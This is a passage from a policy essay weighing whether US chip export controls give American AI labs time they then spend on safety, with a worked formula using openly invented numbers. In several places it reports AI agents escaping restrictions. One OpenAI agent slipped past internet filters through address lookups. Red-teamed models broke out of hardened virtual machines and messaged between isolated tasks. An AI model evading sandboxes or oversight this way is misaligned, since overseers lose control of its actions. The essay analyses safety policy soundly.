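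GPT-4 comes closest to being an exception. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. But that work began before the controls existed, and it delayed the release of a product rather than the research behind the next one.

### What officials wanted the lead for

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the reasoning behind the controls in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before they began. The United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. Sullivan said this was no longer enough in technologies such as advanced chips, where the country needed "as large of a lead as possible".

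BIS gave more specific reasons in the rule it issued on 7 October, saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to modernise its armed forces, develop weapons of mass destruction and violate human rights. It discussed AI mainly as a way to make military planning and decisions faster and more accurate. Neither Sullivan nor BIS mentioned gaining time for safety research as a purpose.

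If the aim is a lead as large as possible, none of it can be used to go slower, because every month of deliberate slowness shrinks it. The idea outlasted the administration. Chhabra used Sullivan's exact phrase in his testimony three years later, and none of his four recommendations would have slowed American AI. The closest was a proposal for voluntary standards under which developers would test their models before release and publish the results. Earlier the same year, his chief executive had suggested using six months of a two-year lead for safety.

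Some supporters of chip controls outside government did have safety in mind. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the controls as one of several measures that safety advocates backed to keep options open until the risks became clearer. The Biden administration pursued safety separately from the chip controls, through an executive order of October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the chip controls, so an American government can evidently drop the safety work while still trying to keep the lead.

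### From 2023 to 2025

If the lead had allowed more safety research, safety's share of AI research should have risen. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety, and it found the same share in a later count that ran to 2023. The number of safety papers roughly quadrupled over each period, but it grew no faster than the rest of AI research. These counts miss unpublished work inside companies, where much alignment research happens, and they cover only the first year or so of the controls. They can rule out a large early shift towards safety but not a later one.

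Government spending shows a similar imbalance. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. BIS, which enforces the chip controls and all other US export controls on commercial goods, got $191 million that year. Britain had started a similar institute with £100 million.

The American institute did useful work with little money, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, taking "safety" out of the name, and told it to examine foreign AI systems as well. It still does safety work, and its tests of DeepSeek and GLM models are some of the best public evidence on Chinese safeguards. But neither its founding nor its survival seems to have depended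 on how far behind China was.

OpenAI made the clearest promise to spend resources on alignment. In July 2023 it created a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged the team 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. The pledge did not grow with OpenAI's compute, so if that compute doubled every year, the pledged amount would equal only 5% of the total after two years.

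OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it, when its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the 20%.

This is the best evidence that people had time and wasted it. OpenAI was ahead of every Chinese lab throughout, and it knew what it wanted the compute for. Leike complained that products had taken priority over safety, and the company's most pressing competitors were American, so another year's lead over China would not have made that compute available.

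There was some diplomacy on AI in these years, but not much. China joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, two weeks after Washington had tightened the chip controls. Their declaration acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but set no limits on developing them.

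American and Chinese officials then met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first formal talks on AI. Chhabra co-led the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese side objected to American restrictions, and the two issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office, although Biden and Xi agreed that November that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American officials were not offering to relax the controls in exchange for restraint, so the talks are weak evidence about whether such an offer would work. They do show that a lead of several months did not by itself prompt American officials to seek a deal on the pace of AI.

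### Whether it was too early

Amodei defends these years by arguing that early time had little use, for legislation as well as for alignment research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that laws written in 2023 and 2024 might have imposed pointless duties and missed the main dangers, because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He cites Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, writing that when the company fixed a list of requirements in advance, ones that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the effort.

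Amodei concludes that transparency was the right policy for the time. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose more about their safety practices. State legislators therefore did something useful in 2025, though nothing suggests that they acted because China was behind.

The defence is much weaker for security. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training a model partly because it wanted to protect the model's weights better. A company can learn to protect weights without having a frontier model, and AI companies knew in 2023 that foreign governments might try to steal their models. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got past its internet restrictions by using the system that looks up website addresses. Security engineers have known for decades that data can leak out that way. Both companies could have done this work earlier, and they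 probably didn't because they were in a hurry.

The record before 2026 partly supports each of the three complaints. Leaks and late rules explain why the controls themselves added little. Amodei's argument is a fair excuse for some of the missing alignment research and legislation. But the companies had a lead of several months and obvious security work to do, and they prioritized other things.

### The slowdowns of 2026

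Companies slowed down or lost access to their models several times in 2026, which had hardly happened before.

| Starting date | What stopped | For how long | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Access to two Anthropic models | 18 days | A government order |
| August | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Two weeks | An attack by OpenAI's agents, and a model that might be too good at hacking |
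| 20 September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | An agent that got past internet restrictions |
| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Time magazine reported that under the new policy the company would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

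That made a lead an explicit condition for slowing down, which the case for using the delay requires. But Anthropic meets the condition only if it is ahead of everyone, and its closest competitors are American. Chip controls could leave every Chinese lab two years behind without meeting the condition.

**The June withdrawal.** On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic decided it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the order followed a scramble of about 24 hours. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told Treasury Secretary Bessent about it. Public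 access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

The government issued the order because it was alarmed, not because it judged that the United States had time to wait. The order may have slowed some research by cutting off Anthropic's foreign staff, but it covered two finished models and did not forbid the company to train new ones. Rasser adds that the legal basis is doubtful, since the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. He also notes that the government had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic since March. He wants Congress to create an agency that can examine such claims and choose a proportionate response. The order matters for the value of a delay because it shows that Washington will interrupt an American company within a day if it is alarmed enough, regardless of what it says about the race with China.

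**OpenAI's pauses.** On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, the top level on the company's own risk scale. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was pausing some work and slowing Astra's development. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed further steps to the evidence about Astra and the summer's attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. According to Axios, the steps included a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning.

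The next pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and using them with tools, after an agent reached a public chatbot from inside a training run. 北京商报's (Beijing Business Today) *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that the agent, which was supposed to be looking for information, tried a search engine without success and then found a gap in the network's filters. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company blocked the route in two separate layers and decided to start a new training run instead of resuming the old one.

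OpenAI used the time. According to its paper *Securing our frontier model training environment*, by October it had moved this work into an offline environment and set its strongest models to attack the barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that should have been isolated from each other. It is far better to discover this in a test than through an accident, and this is the sort of work that people hope a delay will make possible.

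But OpenAI did not need a long lead to pause. The two pauses together lasted about 25 days, and even by Raschka's measure, which gives a short lag, the best Chinese open-weight model was 64 days behind when it launched. OpenAI paused because its systems had misbehaved or might be too dangerous. A company level with China might have been more reluctant, but OpenAI's stated reasons did not depend on China.

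Anthropic had similar incidents. According to 北京商报, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests and found three in which models had reached real systems outside the test because someone had isolated the tests incorrectly. The two affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and suspended training it considered inessential.

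### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. It came 17 days after Amodei's first essay on pacing and four days after OpenAI disclosed the September escape. Amodei writes that the Accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's earlier promise to admit outside evaluators.

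In December, the government set deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have added safety work within four months of signing, which is quick for a government programme. But safety teams and auditors don't require anyone to slow down, and by Scott Alexander's estimate, rules of this kind take only about 2% of a company's compute, so they use up almost none of the lead. Trump signed the Accord the same month he dismissed Amodei's call for a slower pace, so he presumably saw it as compatible with racing. The timing suggests that the summer's incidents and the public argument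 about them prompted the White House to act, but it doesn't prove it.

### Anthropic's six weeks

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is the best candidate for a lead that a developer chose to use. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted this. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

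Amodei also compared the delay with the lead, calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 23% of a six-month lead and 12% of a 12-month one. If "a few months" means three, it is almost half of Anthropic's possible lead over its American competitors. If the lead over China were 18 months, six weeks would be only 8% of it, but the share of Anthropic's lead over American competitors would be the same.

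There is some evidence that the lead over China made the decision easier. Mowshowitz reports that part of Amodei's answer to the objection that China will catch up is that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that Anthropic worries less about China now that American companies have made distillation harder. The commenter also notes that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time that autumn, so Anthropic may have felt safer about its nearest rival too.

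Public pressure is at least as good an explanation. Nolan reports that several well-known safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, and that more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. Days before the protest, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, citing the February change among its reasons. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the announcement followed months of mounting pressure over models that seemed to evade human instructions.

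Another commenter asks whether the delay is real. Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one group of models and need its chips for the later stages anyway, in which case a six-week gap in pretraining would barely slow it down. A third replies that faking such a public statement would be risky, because an employee could expose it. The staff reassignments are stronger evidence of a real delay than the dates, since moving senior people off model-building slows that work whatever the schedule. Outsiders will be better able to judge once the next model appears and they can see whether it came late.

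The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, but the rise may have had little to do with the delay, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had been circulating all weekend. If investors don't mind delays, other companies can't use investors' reaction as an excuse not to delay.

Amodei has called for more than his company has done itself. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he wants legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. Ortutay explains that the last would let the government block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match. For the speed limit, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, while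 Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the industry. Anthropic's wait is about a fifth as long as the one he proposes for everyone, which probably shows how far the company thinks it can go alone.

### Karpf's objection

Karpf would not count on any of this lasting. Writing in September, he argued that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He had particular doubts about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at an AI company would depend on the company for access. If they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if the industry pays them as much as its engineers, they have a reason to please it. Karpf compares them to Arthur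 Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

Much of the record supports him. OpenAI's 20% commitment and Anthropic's promise to pause were both voluntary, and each company abandoned its own within three years. Anthropic has kept its September promise to admit evaluators, and Amodei says they have started work. But that is only two months of evidence, from a period when the company was under intense scrutiny.

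The objection applies to how the time is used as well as to whether it is used. Even a company that honestly intends to spend six months of a lead on safety will decide for itself when the work is finished, and it will decide when stopping would hurt it most. A legal requirement would make the promise harder to abandon. Amodei also asks for one, so he and Karpf disagree more about who should write the rules than about whether rules are needed.

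### The chances for another year

The record can support rough estimates of how likely a further year of delay, from 2027 on, is to be used. These estimates should count only what the extra year would change. American companies will very probably slow down for a few weeks again, because their systems will misbehave again, but they would do that with a six-month lead as well.

The extra year matters for alignment research if American companies slow down by several months more than they otherwise would have. Almost every serious plan for such a slowdown needs a rule binding all the companies. A one-in-four chance that such a rule arrives in time seems reasonable. Amodei has proposed one, and Karpf notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to his September plan. Lotz reports growing calls in Congress for restrictions, and a new Congress sits in January. But the president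 opposes a slowdown, and AI research may be fully automated in only about two years. If the rule comes, there is perhaps an even chance that a longer lead over China makes the slowdown longer. Amodei's argument about the American advantage suggests that it would, but officials who want the largest possible lead would resist giving up any of it. Together, these estimates give about a one-in-eight chance that the extra year leads to a longer slowdown.

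Defenders are the most likely to use the time, but most of what they gain, as with the patching under Project Glasswing, counts toward V. There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that a longer lead prompts additional work, such as funding overstretched volunteer maintainers or stockpiling protective equipment. Governments have tended to act when a threat appeared, and a longer lead postpones that.

The extra year is least likely to be used for an agreement that limits the pace of AI. The meetings at Bletchley, in Geneva and in autumn 2026 produced declarations and a hotline, and Washington has not yet offered China chips in return for restraint. An extra year might make American leaders less afraid to slow down, which would raise the chance of a deal by two percentage points. It might instead convince Beijing that the aim is to keep China behind, which would lower the chance by the same amount.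 The best estimate of the effect is close to zero.

If the one-in-eight and one-in-five chances were independent, there would be a 30% chance that somebody would use the year for alignment research or societal defences. But a government willing to restrain its own companies is also more likely to pay for defences, so the figure is probably nearer 25%. An incident much worse than this summer's could raise it quickly, since incidents have prompted companies and governments to act more than the lead has. Already having the lead would then be useful, because chip controls take years to build one.

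## Putting the estimate together: a worked example

The earlier sum had one chance that somebody uses the year and one value for using it. The three uses differ in both, so each needs its own term:

V = U + a·A + d·D + g·G − R

V now stands for the value of the whole year of delay, and U stands for its value if nobody uses it, which was V in the earlier sum. R replaces C and covers only the loss from a faster race.

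Every value is in percentage points of catastrophic risk avoided. If the delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%, V is 1. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic, since nobody has measured the real values.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| U | Risk avoided if nobody uses the year | 0.2 |
| A | Further risk avoided if American labs spend the whole year on alignment research | 3 |
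| D | Further risk avoided if the year goes fully into extra societal defences | 1 |
| G | Further risk avoided if the year brings an agreement | 2 |
| R | Risk added by a faster race | 0.5 |

The lowercase letters a, d and g stand for how much the extra year changes the probability of each use, so g is negative if the delay makes an agreement less likely.

| Case | a | d | g | Sum | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
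| Nobody uses the year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 − 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Some use | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Heavy use | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 + 2.1 + 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.5 | 3.2 |

With these numbers, an unused year does net harm even though U is above zero, because the faster race does more harm than the unused year does good. If U were 1, roughly what the exposure calculation gave for a yearly risk of 1%, the unused year would be worth 0.5. An unused year is therefore worth having only if U is larger than R.

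To break even, the three uses together must contribute 0.3. Defences alone would be enough at a probability of 0.3, an agreement at 0.15, and alignment research at 0.1. Defences are worth the least if fully used, but they are the most likely to happen, so in the middle case they contribute more than the other two uses combined.

The middle case is sensitive to its inputs. If R is 1.5 instead of 0.5, V falls from 0.6 to −0.4. If R stays at 0.5 but we use the chances estimated from the record since 2022 (about one in eight for alignment research, one in five for extra defences and close to zero for an agreement), V is about 0.3.

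### How large the inputs could be

The closest published counterpart to A comes from Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which models a pause by the leading lab. The model covers the same 18 months as Gan's race model, from fully automated software engineering to AI that beats top human experts. A month's pause is worth

The benefit of waiting another month is the share of later danger that a month of safety research removes, multiplied by the danger still ahead. Subtracting the danger of keeping the current model for that month gives the net benefit.

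Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e⁻ᴴ. At the start of the period, the hazard ahead is 1.386, or a 75% chance of catastrophe. The first month of pausing reduces it by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Each further month reduces it by less, and after a year the remaining hazard is 0.511, or a 40% chance.

That 35-point fall is an assumption. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan also cites lower estimates of the starting risk: 25% from one group of forecasters, and medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. Scaling the model's hazards down to those figures gives very different values for A.

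| Risk without a pause | Risk with a one-year pause | A |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 35 |
| 25% | 10% | 15 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3 |

An A of 3 therefore suits someone who puts the risk at about 5%. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, A would be about 1.9 for the same person. If the research achieved nothing, A would be slightly negative, because the pause would only prolong the use of a risky model.

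The same arithmetic gives a rough check on R. At a starting risk of 5%, losing a month of safety research at the beginning of the period adds about 0.4 points to the risk, so R would be 0.5 if the controls brought the American system forward by a little over a month. At a starting risk of 75%, losing the same month would add about three points.

Estimates of G can be larger still. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives an example in which the chance of human extinction is 50% if one's own country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. An agreement would then be worth at least 40 points, and a two-percentage-point change in its probability would be worth 0.8 points, more than the whole of V in the middle case. The essay also points out that each country may prefer to go slowly if it expects the other to do the same.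 Controls could therefore do a lot of good or a lot of damage through g, depending on whether they lead each country to expect the other to go slowly or to rush.

### What a simple sum leaves out

The sum treats the uses as separate, but some of them draw on the same lead. If American labs use 12 months of the running example's 18-month lead for alignment research, negotiators have much less of it to offer China. Suppose the year can go to a slowdown or an agreement but not both. In the heavy-use case, both would otherwise happen with a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Removing the agreement's two points when both would have happened lowers V from 3.2 to about 2.8.

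A slowdown could also help the talks. Lifland would pause first partly because doing so would show China that the United States is serious. On that view, a and g rise together, so the sum is too low.

Defensive work can go ahead alongside either, because the work of browser makers and vaccine factories doesn't use up the lead. The exception is work that needs the leader's newest model. If the American lab slows by a year, defenders get that model a year later, and their head start over the Chinese model shrinks from 18 months to six. A slowdown can also reduce U, because part of U comes from that head start.

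Risk reductions from different uses of the year don't simply add up. Suppose the starting risk is 10%, and that full use of the year for alignment would on its own remove 3 percentage points, for defences 1, and for an agreement 2. If each removes the same proportion of whatever risk the others leave (30%, 10% and 20%), all three together remove about 5 points, rather than the 6 you'd get by adding them.

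The sum doesn't account for when the delay happens, although a year close to dangerous capability differs from an early one, as Amodei argued about 2023. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a related argument, that safety work may go best just before the risky system arrives. If so, an early delay gains little.

Waiting too long to pause is also a mistake. In Gan's model, a month of pausing at the usual level of safety research is no longer worthwhile after month 15.9 of the 18-month period. By then the current AI model is dangerous to keep running, and little future danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. The best time for a one-year pause is usually at or near the start of the period. It moves to about month nine only if both later models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early goes out of date. Even then, waiting gains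 only about three percentage points out of 48.

These 18 months all come after the period Amodei was discussing, so the two arguments are compatible. Together they favour using the lead once AI can do much of the research but before it becomes very dangerous to run. *Slowing AI* therefore advises anyone who slows AI early to preserve the leaders' lead for later. A temporary ban on very large training runs would shrink that lead, because trailing labs would catch up during it. Chip controls help preserve the lead over China because they hold China back.

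The value of an extra year also depends on the size of the existing lead. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) bases Plan C on a lead of two to nine months and Plan B on a lead of one to three years. Adding a year to a six-month lead moves the United States from Plan C's range to Plan B's. Adding a year to a two-year lead changes much less, because the lead stays within Plan B's range.

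### How a sceptic and a supporter would fill it in

Sceptics' first objection is that the controls may not produce a year of delay. Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that they have strengthened rival AI ecosystems, and Chatham House expects that controls alone will largely fail to give the United States more time. In the middle case above, a full year's delay has benefits of 1.1 before subtracting R. If those benefits shrink in proportion to the delay while R stays at 0.5, the controls must cause a delay of about five and a half months to break even.

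A sceptic may also think that a real delay is worth little. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI capabilities will spread even faster than past weapons did, so that a temporary lead brings "only minimal rewards". On that view, U would be near zero.

Supporters of export controls see more value in the delay itself. CNAS's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025) calls the controls a "strategic speed bump" meant to keep America ahead and limit China's military capabilities, neither of which requires anyone to slow down. Anthropic adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of last year, which is a reason to think their systems add danger of their own.

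Supporters also expect a smaller R. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps that puts the total computing power of Huawei's chip output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, which gives little sign that the controls have helped China catch up. Amodei conceded to Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk in 2025 that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but he thought this almost irrelevant because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. He was less hopeful about agreements, and guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer.

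None of these writers has published numbers for the formula, so the table is a rough translation of the two positions into numbers, with A, D and G left at 3, 1 and 2.

| Term | Sceptic | Supporter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| a·A | 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.45 |
| d·D | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.3 |
| g·G | −0.05 × 2 = −0.1 | 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 | 0.2 |
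| −R | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| V | −0.65 | 2.0 | 2.65 |

Supporters and sceptics disagree most about U. With other numbers, they could disagree more about R, but better evidence on Chinese chip production and American spending would narrow that gap. The dispute about U is partly about what counts as a catastrophe, which no experiment will settle. A supporter who thinks Chinese military dominance would be a catastrophe counts its prevention in U, while a sceptic who thinks American dominance would be just as bad does not.

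They may disagree less about a. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy whose other half is to widen America's own lead in compute. Someone who favours that strategy expects the United States to use the time to go faster, and could set a at zero and still support the controls because of U.

### Mistakes to look for

Someone checking another person's estimate should look for these mistakes in particular:

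- Counting the lag as delay. Some of the lag comes from a shortage of capital. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, about 12 times what Alibaba plans to invest over three years.

- Treating a delay to the Chinese system as a delay to the first dangerous system, which will be American if American labs stay ahead.

- Counting the same months twice. Suppose patching with the leader's newest model is worth 0.3 and would happen anyway. It belongs in U. An assessor who also includes it in d·D overstates V by up to 0.3, which is half of V in the middle case.

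- Assuming that labs will use the time because they could. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes the reverse, that leading companies lean towards pressing on and will accept a large risk of an AI takeover to win. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

- Taking the length of an announced pause as the time gained. Lifland estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues, as Anthropic is doing, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

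- Entering the total chance of a use instead of the change that the extra year makes.

- Mixing people's estimates of the overall risk. Someone who takes A from a forecaster who expects catastrophe with a probability of 75%, and R from one who puts it at 5%, will find almost any delay worthwhile.
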